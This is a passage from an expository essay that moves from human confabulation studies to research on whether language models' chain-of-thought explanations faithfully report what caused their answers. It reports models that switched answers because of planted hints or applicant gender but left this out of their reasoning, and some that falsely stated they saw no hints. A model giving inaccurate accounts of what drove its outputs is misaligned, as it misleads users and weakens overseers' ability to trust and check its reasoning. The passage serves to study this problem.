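The larger question is whether people also invent their reasons when nobody has tricked them. In their 2006 article, Johansson and colleagues looked for differences between people's explanations of ordinary choices and of exchanged ones. They ran the experiment again with 80 participants, who each made 15 choices and explained six, three of which involved an exchange. Participants noticed 27.5% of the exchanges. After removing these and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of ordinary choices and 163 of exchanged ones.

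The researchers expected people to sound different when explaining a choice they had not made, perhaps by hesitating more, giving less detail or showing less enthusiasm. They counted pauses, laughter, expressions of doubt, nouns, adjectives and many other features. Only two measures differed significantly, both in the longer explanations, for which the experimenter had encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. People explaining a choice they had made used slightly more nouns (8.9% of their words, compared with 7.8%) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7%, compared with 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the transcripts from 2005, and neither was significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers made about fifty comparisons, so they could expect two or three significant results by chance.

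The method could detect some differences, since it found more than twenty between the explanations of men and women. But with 117 long explanations of ordinary choices and 82 of exchanged ones, a single comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed moderate differences. The 2005 experiment had also found one difference between the two kinds of explanation. People questioned their own motives more often after an exchange, though in only 5% of those explanations.

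Even if the two sets of explanations really are indistinguishable, that would not show that they are equally false. Suppose everyone explains a choice by looking at the photograph in their hand and naming something attractive about it. After an exchange, the photograph shows a different woman, so their reasons may have nothing to do with the woman they chose. In an ordinary round, it shows the woman they did choose, and what they find attractive about her now may well be what attracted them a few seconds earlier. The same habit could therefore produce mostly false reasons after an exchange and mostly true ones in ordinary rounds.

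The exchanged explanations also come from a selected set of choices. The researchers had to leave out every exchange that people noticed, and people probably noticed most often when they clearly remembered the face they had chosen. The ordinary explanations include such choices. If people would have noticed exchanges at the same rate in the ordinary rounds, about 63 of the 228 explanations came from choices where they would have noticed one. Nobody knows which 63, so, as with the students who said Tide, the group's results cannot show that any one participant's reason was false.

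### Moore and Haggard's objections

James Moore and Patrick Haggard, cognitive neuroscientists at University College London, accepted in a published commentary that the participants had confabulated, and thought that people might justify their real choices by the same process. But they doubted that the results extended to choices in general. They thought the experiment put people in an artificial situation where they had to either accept that their action had somehow failed or find a new reason for it, and finding a reason was easier. They also thought that few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, and suggested testing moral decisions instead. They added that participants might have suspected an exchange but been unwilling to tell the experimenter.

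Johansson and colleagues replied that they had claimed less than Moore and Haggard suggested. They said their results suggested only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision, and that they still had to test the harder hypothesis that ordinary explanations are also partly confabulated. This is more cautious than their 2005 article, which raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting needs to be defended.

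They answered the complaint about artificial choices with an experiment in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and said which they preferred. The experimenters secretly switched the contents of the containers, and the shoppers then sampled what they thought was their choice again and explained it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and fewer than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit. Choosing a jam or a tea is more ordinary than choosing between two faces but no more important, so Moore and Haggard's question about moral decisions remained open.

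The suspicion that participants were hiding what they had noticed is less convincing. Before revealing the trick, the experimenters asked those who had reported nothing whether they would notice such an exchange in a hypothetical experiment, and 84% said they would. Many participants were astonished when they then learned of the trick. Even if some had kept quiet out of politeness, their reasons would still be false. A man who saw that he had the wrong photograph and praised the woman's dark hair to avoid embarrassing the experimenter would be giving a reason he knew was false.

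### Asking how instead of why

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether people could do better with help. They repeated the experiment with 30 students and the photographs from the 2006 study. After one of the three exchanges, the interviewer handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the participant before letting them turn it over. The interviewer asked the participant to think back to the moment of choosing, picture the faces again, and describe what they had looked at and in what order, but never asked why they had chosen that face.

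Participants detected 20 of 25 exchanges after such an interview, compared with 16 of 48 without one. These totals include people who identified the photograph only after learning about the trick, sometimes along with wrong guesses. Counting only those who noticed at once, or who immediately and clearly named the photograph around the time they learned of the trick, widens the difference to 17 of 25 compared with 9 of 48. However, the interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, while without an interview the photograph was out of sight for about two seconds.

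The interviewer also performed the card trick, and so knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues defended this as following the original procedure, and they checked the transcripts to confirm that the interviewer had not described the faces. The interviewer could still have conveyed by tone or expression that something was wrong with the photograph. That might explain some of the difference, but the difference is probably too large for it to explain all of it.

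The result suggests that people in the original experiment had not forgotten the face. They were looking at a photograph while someone asked them why they had chosen it, and they described what they saw. Petitmengin and colleagues also concluded that their participants' detailed accounts of how they had chosen were reliable. But detecting the exchange tests whether someone remembers a face, and the interviewer had repeatedly asked participants to picture the face. A participant who remembers a lock of blond hair may be wrong that it was why she chose the face. Petitmengin and colleagues suggested comparing such accounts with recordings of eye movements. These would show whether a participant who describes starting with the left-hand face did so, but not what persuaded her.

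### What the identical stockings prove

A shopper who cites a difference between identical goods may still be right about why she chose. If a shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's study said that she chose the right-most pair of stockings because it was sheerer, she was wrong about the stockings, which were identical. But sheerness influences a shopper through how sheer the stockings seem to her, and identical things can seem different. That pair may have felt finer than the others, perhaps because she handled it last, and she may have chosen it for that reason. She would then be wrong only in thinking that the stockings themselves differed.

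She may instead have settled on the last pair for no reason she knew of, and thought of sheerness only when the interviewer asked. Her answer would be the same in either case, so the experiment cannot show which happened. It might have if the interviewer had asked her to rate each pair as she handled it, before telling her that she would have to choose. If shoppers rated the right-most pair no higher than the rest, it would be harder to believe that they chose it because it felt better.

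It is much less plausible that the man who praised dark hair chose because of a false impression. He would have had to mistake a blond woman's hair for dark, and the colour he thought he saw would have had to match the hair of the woman beside her by coincidence.

Because the pairs of stockings were identical, no quality of the stockings can explain why any shopper picked one pair over the others, even if she did not choose the right-most pair. Suppose the experimenters had secretly swapped the pair she chose with another before she arrived. She would have seen and felt the same things and, leaving chance aside, pointed to the same place on the table, so she would have ended up with a different pair. Only the pair's place, or something that went with its place, such as when she handled it, can explain why she picked it over the others.

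This does not prove that all the shoppers who denied an effect of position were wrong, because it would hold even if the 52 shoppers had divided evenly among the four pairs. It would also apply to a woman who liked whichever pair she happened to be touching when the interviewer spoke. A shopper who said that position had not affected her presumably meant that she was not drawn to things because they were on the right. The evidence against that claim is the group's preference for the right, which does not show which shoppers had that preference.

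*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues that sceptics are wrong to judge introspection by whether people can identify the psychological causes of a decision process, because its proper object is the process itself. On this view, a shopper's report that she compared the fabrics and that the last one seemed best could be accurate even if she has no idea why it seemed best. This defence would not apply if she added that the stocking's position had no influence on her, because that is a claim about causes.

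### When the experimenter supplies the cause

In some neurological patients, experimenters can control what information reaches the part of the brain that makes a choice. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, an experimenter can show a picture to only one hemisphere. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

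The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga described a patient whose left hemisphere saw a chicken claw while the right saw a snow scene. The patient then chose related pictures from a set that both hemispheres could see. The right hand pointed to a chicken and the left hand to a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributed such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which constantly produces explanations for what the person does.

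The first half of the patient's answer was probably true, because the speaking hemisphere had seen the claw and controlled the hand that picked the chicken. The patient explained the shovel just as fluently in the same sentence, but left out the snow.

*An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*, a teaching summary of Gazzaniga's account, gives this one answer and no count of trials. A single trial could have come out this way by chance. Suppose the left hand chose from four pictures and would have picked each equally often if the right hemisphere had seen nothing relevant. If the hand always picks the shovel after the right hemisphere sees snow, the risk ratio is 4, and Tian and Pearl's bounds give a probability of necessity of exactly 0.75. With 20 pictures it would be 0.95. An experimenter can also repeat the test with other pictures, though all the evidence would still come from one patient.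 If the hand chose correctly from four pictures five times in a row, the odds against doing so by luck would be about a thousand to one.

It would show that the snow mattered, and so that the patient's explanation left out a cause. To show that the chicken shed was a false reason, the experimenter would also have to show that the claw made no difference to the left hand's choice. The natural test is to keep the snow and replace the claw with something unrelated to chickens or sheds. If the left hand still picks the shovel every time, the claw was not needed. The operation gives good reason to expect this, since the picture of the claw did not go to the hemisphere that controls the left hand.

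It is less clear that such a patient has failed at introspection. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A divided mind*, studied a patient known as P.S., who had extensive language abilities in both hemispheres. They concluded that each hemisphere seemed to have mental properties that should count as conscious. If that is right, the hemisphere that explained the shovel was explaining a choice the other hemisphere had made. Like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, it had to work out a plausible cause from outside. The patient's answer shows how readily a person can give a confident explanation without the relevant information, but not that people whose hemispheres are connected lack that information when they explain their own choices.

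The patients are also few and unusual. They had severe epilepsy before their operations, and *Discovering the Unique Individuals Behind Split-brain Patient Anonymity* notes that those who recovered fastest and had the fewest complications took part in the most experiments. Researchers may also have chosen patients because they were available and able to do the tasks. This makes it hard to say how often even other split-brain patients would answer the same way, though it doesn't weaken the evidence about a particular patient's answer.

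Moore and Haggard cited another patient, known as CU, who had *utilisation behaviour*, a condition in which people with frontal-lobe damage use objects around them without consciously intending to. Examiners left an apple and a knife on the corner of a desk, and CU peeled the apple and ate it. When they asked why, CU said it was there. CU admitted having just eaten and thought the apple belonged to the examiner, but again gave its presence as the reason. Moore and Haggard presented this explanation as a rationalisation after the event. But if the sight of an object is enough to set off such a patient's actions, "because it is here" may be close to the truth.

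Direct stimulation of the brain gives an experimenter even closer control over the cause. Moore and Haggard described a 1991 study in which Itzhak Fried and colleagues passed a current through the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, while evaluating patients for neurosurgery. At low currents the patients reported urges to make particular movements, and at higher currents they made them. Moore and Haggard took this as evidence that people's sense of their own actions comes partly from the processes that prepare the actions, because the patients felt the urge before there was any movement to explain.

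These patients reported urges, not reasons, so the study did not test explanations, but it shows how complicated such a test would be. Suppose a patient moves her arm under stimulation and says she did it because she felt like moving it. If the current produced the urge and the urge produced the movement, her reason is true, just as a shopper's would be if the last pair of stockings really did feel finer to her. The patient would be wrong only if she added that the electrode had nothing to do with the urge. The surgeon could test that claim in her case alone by switching the current on and off without telling her and checking whether the urge came and went with it.

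## What does changing a model's input show about one of its explanations?

A surgeon who switches a current on and off is comparing two moments in a patient's life, and the patient may have changed in between or may remember the first. Researchers who study language models, which are programs that write text in response to text, can avoid both problems. They can run a model on a question, change one thing in the question, and run the same model again. The model does not change between runs, and if each run starts a new conversation, the first cannot affect the second. Under those two conditions, the second run shows what the model would have written if the first question had included the change, just as flipping Holland's light switch shows what would have happened otherwise.

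Most models choose each word partly at random, so their answers can differ even when nobody has changed the question. Researchers can turn off the randomness by setting the *temperature*, which controls it, to zero. The model then always chooses the word it calculates to be most probable, so the same input should produce the same output.

### Two runs of the same model

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the influence of hints in four steps:

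1. Run the model on a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a wrong option, keep everything else the same, and run the model again.
3. Check whether the answer has changed to the hinted option.
4. If it has, check whether the explanation in the second run acknowledges the hint.

One of the hints was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believed a certain option was correct. The explanation was the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer.

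If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the researcher has observed both potential responses and doesn't have to estimate the individual effect. The hint was a but-for cause of the answer C. The argument about the students who said Tide lacked a premise of this kind.

Here is how 100 questions might turn out.

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Number of questions |
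|---|---|---|
| Hinted option | Hinted option | 8 |
| Another option | Hinted option | 30 |
| Hinted option | Another option | 2 |
| Another option | Another option | 60 |

The model gives the hinted option 10 times without the hint and 38 times with it. From these totals alone, a researcher could use Tian and Pearl's bounds to calculate that the hint changed between 28 and 38 of the 38 answers. The paired runs identify the 30 answers among those 38 that the hint changed.

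Suppose 20 of those 30 explanations leave out the hint. The researcher can list these 20 by question number, and each omits a but-for cause. Nobody could identify the students' false denials this way.

### How often explanations leave out the hint

The best-known early experiments with language models relied on a group result, as Nisbett and Wilson had. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with a built-in bias, for instance by arranging the options so that the correct answer always had the same letter. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and that the explanations never mentioned the arrangement. A fall in accuracy is an average effect, which shows that some answers changed. To find out which ones, researchers must compare the model's answers to the biased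 and unbiased versions of each question.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues made such comparisons by adding six types of hint to questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They looked only at answers that had switched to the hinted option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Researchers call these percentages faithfulness rates, where *faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation states what produced the output. Each rate combines verdicts on single answers into a measure of the model's explanations as a whole.

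Some answers may switch to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to what the hint says. Suppose each of the 100 questions has four options, and eight answers switched to an option that was neither the original answer nor the hinted one. Each question has two such options, so if whatever caused these switches leads to each new option equally often, it also caused about four of the 30 switches to the hinted option.

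Chen and colleagues corrected their rates for this. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give the corrected score as

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\times\frac{\text{switched answers whose explanation names the hint}}{\text{switched answers}}\right)$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that allows for switches due to chance. In the example, one could set α to 26/30, the estimated share of switches that were not due to chance. The rate of acknowledgement then rises from 10 in 30, or 33%, to 10 in 26, or 38%. This assumes that none of the four chance switches came with an explanation that named the hint.

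The correction makes the rate more accurate, but it also makes the judgment of each answer less certain. If four of the 20 explanations that omit the hint are for chance switches, only 16 left out something the hint had contributed, and the calculation does not show which 16. With the randomness turned off, all 30 switches still depended on adding the sentence, but it is uncertain whether each depended on the sentence's meaning or only on the presence of extra words.

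A better test design can reduce this uncertainty. *CRoS* (2026) describes a test that uses only open-ended questions the model first answered correctly, then adds a hint at a wrong answer. If the extra sentence merely disrupts the model's answer, the model will often give the hinted answer by chance when there are only four options, but it is very unlikely to do so when the question is open-ended.

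Testing only misleading hints is a limitation, because models may treat helpful hints differently. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Ten thousand switched answers

Young's own experiment used 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and 12 models that their developers have released for others to run. In 29,880 runs with the five text hints, the models switched answers 10,276 times. A language model acting as judge classified 7,161 of the explanations for these switches, or 69.7%, as acknowledging the hint. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young published the outputs and judgements, so readers can look up any of the 3,115 explanations that failed the test.

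Young did not correct these rates for chance, but the sixth hint gives a rough idea of how much a correction might matter. It moved the target option to the top of the list without adding any text, and switched only 186 of 5,976 answers to the target, or about 3%. If adding an irrelevant sentence would have switched answers at the same rate, about 930 of the 10,276 switches were unrelated to the hints' content. If the explanations for all 930 omitted the hint, they would make up 30% of the explanations that omitted it, and 77% of the explanations for the remaining switches would acknowledge the hint. Reordering the options affects a question differently from adding a sentence, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

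What an explanation acknowledges is also more open to disagreement than whether an answer switched. Young used a second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It classified 8,485 explanations as acknowledging the hint, so the two methods must have disagreed about at least 1,324. For the hint about the professor, the two methods gave rates of 53.9% and 97.3%. An explanation may mention the professor's view only to note that it matches a calculation the model has already written out. The phrase search would count that as acknowledgment, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

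The result also depends on which text counts as the explanation. The models that Young tested write a long draft of their reasoning and then a shorter answer for the user. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the drafts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 93% and zero. Someone who reads only the final answer would therefore miss an acknowledgement that appears only in the draft.

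These choices help explain why rates for the same model vary so much. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported 39%, James Chua and Owain Evans reported 59%, and Young found 74.8%. Young suggests that this last rate is higher than Chen and colleagues' because the hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have been updated. None of these rates can be read as the chance that DeepSeek-R1's next explanation will be complete.

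Smaller models do worse in some recent tests. Luo and colleagues took 2,000 multiple-choice questions and added a passing opinion from the user, such as a remark that the user liked one of the options. Corrected for chance, the score was 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma-4-12B. When the researchers told the models to ignore the user's opinion and decide on the evidence, the scores fell to 1.9% and zero. The instruction may have stopped some answers from switching, but when an answer did switch, the user's opinion almost never appeared in the explanation as the reason.

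### Many runs of one question

Hints are convenient because researchers know exactly what they have added. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, instead changed facts that were already in the question. They had a second language model list the facts, then remove or replace each one. They ran the original question and each edited version 50 times with the randomness left on, and measured how far each edit shifted the distribution of answers. The question's faithfulness score was the correlation between the size of each fact's effect and how often the explanations cited that fact.

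In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

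This is strong evidence that gender influenced the answers to that question. But the individual effect that Matton and colleagues estimate is on the model's answers to one question across runs, not on any single answer. Some of the 74 runs that chose the woman might have chosen the same applicant if she had been a man. This conclusion is more like what MacCoun could say about one student after 32 judgments than what Young could say about one switched answer.

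Even the score for a single question is uncertain. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale, and the model had to say who was generally incompetent or answer that this was undetermined. The men's wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned wealth and always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect. The score was −0.34, and its 90% interval was wide, from −0.92 to 0.28, because the correlation was calculated from only three facts.

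Matton and colleagues made such estimates steadier by using the model's answers to other questions in the same dataset, assuming that similar facts have effects of similar size. This is sensible when data are scarce, but the result for one question then partly reflects the other questions. The scores for whole datasets are averages over 30 questions and also have wide intervals. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, and all three intervals overlapped. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively.

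The bake-sale question also shows that removing a fact and swapping it can reveal different influences on a model's answer. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models cited the question's ambiguity in their explanations. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who was asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues inferred that training to avoid harmful answers had made the models more cautious when a question mentioned social status. Swapping the men's wealth, rather than removing it, also made both GPT models more likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now described as rich.

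### What else did the edit change?

The paired test shows that an answer depended on the edit. To conclude that the answer depended on a particular factor, a researcher must also know that the edit changed nothing else that could have affected it.

Models can respond to very small changes in wording. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model perform worse. It says that tests of faithfulness rarely measure this general sensitivity separately. *Compared to What?* (2026) measured it for decisions about medical cases by comparing targeted edits with harmless paraphrases. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, the edit changed the answers more than resampling the same prompt did. But the paraphrases showed that general sensitivity to wording could explain some of these effects, so comparing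 the edits only with resampling would have greatly overstated how many were real.

These results concern sets of 100 cases, but a researcher can apply the same idea to one answer. Suppose a model answers A, then switches to C after reading that a professor favours C. The researcher can replace the hint with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. If the answer stays at A, extra words alone were not enough to change it. The researcher can also change which option the hint names. If the model answers B when the professor favours B, and D when the professor favours D, it was almost certainly following the professor. If the added sentence only made the model pick one of the four options at random, its answers would match all three hints once in 64 attempts on average.

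Facts that depend on each other are harder to separate. Luo and colleagues note that removing one may change what the rest of the text means, and Matton and colleagues report that their method sometimes fails for this reason. In one of their medical questions, a patient fervently denies being underweight, but the hospital has found that she is anorexic. If an editor removes only the hospital's finding, her denial may look like a plain statement of fact. If the model's answer then changes, the cause could be the missing finding, the new meaning of her denial, or both.

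### Omissions and denials

An explanation that supports C on its merits without mentioning the professor omits an influence but does not deny it. Luo and colleagues nevertheless treat an explanation as implying that every fact it does not credit was irrelevant.

That inference is reasonable in some cases. Someone who asks why a model preferred one nurse, and reads a list of her traits and skills, will conclude that gender played no part. But every answer in these experiments also depended on the instruction to pick an option, and nobody would call an explanation misleading for leaving that out. The paired test shows that an explanation omits something, but whether the omission is misleading depends on what a reader would expect the explanation to include.

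*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models used a hint while stating "I don't see any hints in this question". That statement is false because the hint was there, and a researcher can show this without running the model again. If a model instead says that the hint was present but had no influence, a researcher can refute the claim only by removing the hint and finding that the answer changes.

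### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, objected that tests that add hints to a model's input confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model's calculations run along many paths at once, so an explanation must leave things out to fit into a short sequence of sentences. In their view, an explanation's omission of a hint does not show that the reasons it does give are wrong.

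They first reproduced the usual result in three small models with the randomness turned off. They gave each model a hint towards an option it had not chosen. Among the answers that switched, at least 80% of the explanations left out the hint. They then tested whether those explanations had contributed to the answers. In one check, they replaced the whole explanation with three dots and had the model answer again. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. So at least some of the explanations that left out the hint had affected the answer.

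They also separated two ways in which a hint can act. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *p*(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading a certain question followed by certain reasoning. The two effects are the averages, over many questions, of

$$\text{direct}=p(\text{hinted question, original reasoning})-p(\text{original question, original reasoning})$$

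$$\text{indirect}=p(\text{original question, hinted reasoning})-p(\text{original question, original reasoning})$$

where the hinted reasoning is what the model wrote after reading the hint. Suppose that the model gives the hinted answer with a probability of 0.1 when it reads the original question and reasoning. If this rises to 0.3 when the researchers add only the hint, the direct effect is 0.2. If it rises to 0.5 when they add only the reasoning that the hint produced, the indirect effect is 0.4.

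For the hint about a professor, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning pushed the models towards the hinted answer even when the hint was absent and the reasoning did not mention it. This is good evidence that a model's explanation does not always just justify an answer it had already reached. There were exceptions in later tests on larger models. When the hint was a label giving the answer, Qwen-3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

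But reasoning can help produce an answer without showing where the answer came from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a chain of thought may be necessary for an answer yet leave out important information from the prompt. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up through the reasoning without appearing in it. The model's argument for C would then be a real cause of its answer, like the fineness a shopper felt in the last pair of stockings, but the model would still have argued for something else if the prompt hadn't mentioned the professor.

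Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is less convincing. They reasoned that if an explanation omits the hint only because it is short, further attempts should eventually produce one that includes it. They turned random sampling back on, generated 128 responses to each question, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would name the hint. For the professor hint and one model, Gemma-3-4b, this chance reached about 0.9 with 16 explanations.

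A low rate of acknowledgement is enough to produce that figure. If each explanation has only a 13% chance of naming the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava replied to the charge of selecting favourable cases by noting that further attempts made little difference for other kinds of hint. But we would also expect that result if explanations hardly ever name those hints. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, 16 attempts would produce an acknowledgement only 8% of the time. In any case, naming the hint in the fourteenth explanation does not make the first one, which the user read, any more complete.

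The verdicts on individual explanations were also unreliable. The model used to judge whether an explanation named the hint agreed with the researchers 80% of the time, but only 36% of the explanations it marked as naming the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of those that did. Agreement could be this high because most explanations did not name the hint. If 15 in 100 did, a model that identified five of them and wrongly marked eight others would still be right about 82 of the 100. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the main checks on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

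Barez and colleagues answered briefly in the 2026 version of their paper. They accepted the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but thought any notable amount was still dangerous. They also agreed that a faithful explanation need not describe every internal calculation, but held that it must identify all the causally important factors and how they relate. By that standard, an explanation that leaves out the hint is unfaithful because it is incomplete, even if everything in it is true.

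This dispute is partly about the word "unfaithful" and partly about whether the omission matters to someone who relies on the explanation. On the second question, Barez and colleagues have the better case. A hint that reverses an answer is a sentence in the prompt, not a detail of the model's internal calculations, and an explanation could mention it in a few words. Zaman and Srivastava themselves suggest that an explanation has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction.

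Luo and colleagues tested something close to this. They had another language model predict how the first would answer an altered question, with and without seeing its explanation. They did this for the questions on which the hint had changed the answer, and scored the benefit of the explanation as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without explanation}}{1-\text{accuracy without explanation}}$$

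For Gemma-4-12B the score was −0.19, with an interval that excluded zero. At that score, a predictor that was right 60% of the time without the explanations would be right only about 52% of the time with them. For Qwen3.5-9B the score was −0.08, which could have been due to chance. So the explanations seem to have made at least one model's behaviour harder to predict.

### When the answer stays the same

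A paired test can also check a factor that an explanation does cite. If a model's explanation for choosing an applicant cites her degree, a researcher can remove the degree and run the model again. If the model now chooses someone else, the degree made a difference. But if it chooses her again, the explanation may still be true.

Without the degree, something else in her file may have been enough to produce the same choice. Barez and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which one route through a model takes over when researchers block another. The degree may also have had an effect too small to change the choice. Suppose that removing it lowers the model's probability of choosing her from 0.95 to 0.60. With the randomness turned off, the model will choose her both times, despite the large drop. Researchers can detect such an effect if they can see the model's probabilities, or estimate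 them from many sampled answers, as Matton and colleagues did.

It is therefore easier to show that one explanation left out an influence than that it cited a false one. Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by asking for an explanation that makes a definite prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models answer a question and then make the smallest edit to the input that would change their answer. The researchers could then test the explanation by running the model on the edited input, without having to judge what the explanation meant. If the answer stays the same, the model was wrong about what would change it.

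A successful edit proves less, because a model could change almost any answer by rewriting most of the text. The researchers therefore also measured how close each edited text was to the original and whether the edit altered the words people had marked as relevant. Even a small edit that changes the answer may not show what mattered in the first run. If a model approves a loan and then proposes changing "employed" to "bankrupt", the edit may well reverse the decision, but the original file did not mention bankruptcy.

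Other researchers look for faults without planting anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard test questions. One sign of unfaithfulness it describes is when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. This method avoids the worry that explanations fail only when experimenters try to mislead the model. But the two answers show only that at least one is wrong, not what led the model to say yes or whether either explanation left that out.

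## Does random sampling bring the gap back for models?

The paired test is straightforward when researchers turn the randomness off, but most people use language models with it on. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and separate software, called the sampler, draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models perform worse without this randomness.

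Suppose a researcher runs a question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with one, and the share of A answers rises from 40% to 60%. The 20-point difference is an average effect over many runs of one prompt, as in Matton and colleagues' test with the two nursing applicants. Someone who asked the question once has only one run.

### One set of probabilities, three verdicts

Suppose the only possible answers are A and B, and one run with the hint produced A. Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability that this run would have produced B without the hint between 1/3 and 1. More runs cannot narrow this range, because whether the hint changed this run's answer depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into answers.

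A sampler could give each option a share of the numbers from 1 to 100, then draw one number. Here are three ways to work out what would have happened without the hint.

| Procedure | Numbers that give A with the hint | Numbers that give A without the hint | Share of A answers that depended on the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, with A always first in line | 1–60 | 1–40 | 1/3 |
| A new number for the second run | 1–60 | 1–40 | 0.6 |
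| Same number, with the more probable option first in line | 1–60 | 61–100 | 1 |

The first two procedures match the detergent example, where students either kept the same draw or drew again. In the first, the hint changes the answer only for numbers from 41 to 60. In the last row, B is more probable without the hint, so it is assigned the numbers from 1 to 60, and every run that answered A with the hint would have answered B without it. All three procedures produce A in 60% of runs with the hint and 40% without it.

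Running the model once with the hint and once without it is the second procedure, which can make a factor look more powerful than it is. Suppose the researcher adds an irrelevant sentence that leaves the chance of A at 60%. After a run that answers A, the next run will answer B 40% of the time.

Turning the randomness off doesn't show what happened in the sampled run either. The model would then answer B without the hint and A with it, which would make it look as if every A had depended on the hint. Turning it off can also hide an effect altogether, as in the example of the applicant's degree.

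### Replaying the random draws

To find out what one run would have produced without the hint, a researcher has to remove the hint and keep the sampler's random draws the same. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a method for doing this for a medical question, whether a patient who died would have lived under different treatment. Its opening example shows why the choice of sampler matters. The example has four outcomes, which could equally be the answers to a multiple-choice question.

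| Answer | Chance with the hint | Chance without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 25% |
| C | 30% | 25% |
| D | 20% | 50% |

Suppose a run with the hint answered B. If the sampler lists the options alphabetically, the run must have drawn a number from 26 to 50. Without the hint, any of those numbers would have produced C. If the sampler puts D before C, the same numbers would have produced D. The result C is odd, because removing the hint made C less likely and didn't change the chance of B.

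Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition, *counterfactual stability*, that excludes such verdicts. A run that produced outcome *i* can switch to outcome *j* only if the change multiplies the probability of *j* by more than it multiplies the probability of *i*. In the example, the change leaves the probability of B the same, multiplies that of C by 0.83 and multiplies that of D by 2.5, so B can switch to D but not to C. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, the assumption under which the probability of necessity equals its lower bound.

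One sampler that satisfies the condition uses the Gumbel-max method. It adds a random number *g* to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total:

$$\text{choice}=\underset{j}{\arg\max}\,\left(\log p_j+g_j\right),\qquad g_j=-\log(-\log u_j)$$

Each *u* is a separate random number between 0 and 1. The formula for *g* makes the sampler pick each option with its assigned probability. To replay a run, the researcher keeps the values of *g* and changes the probabilities.

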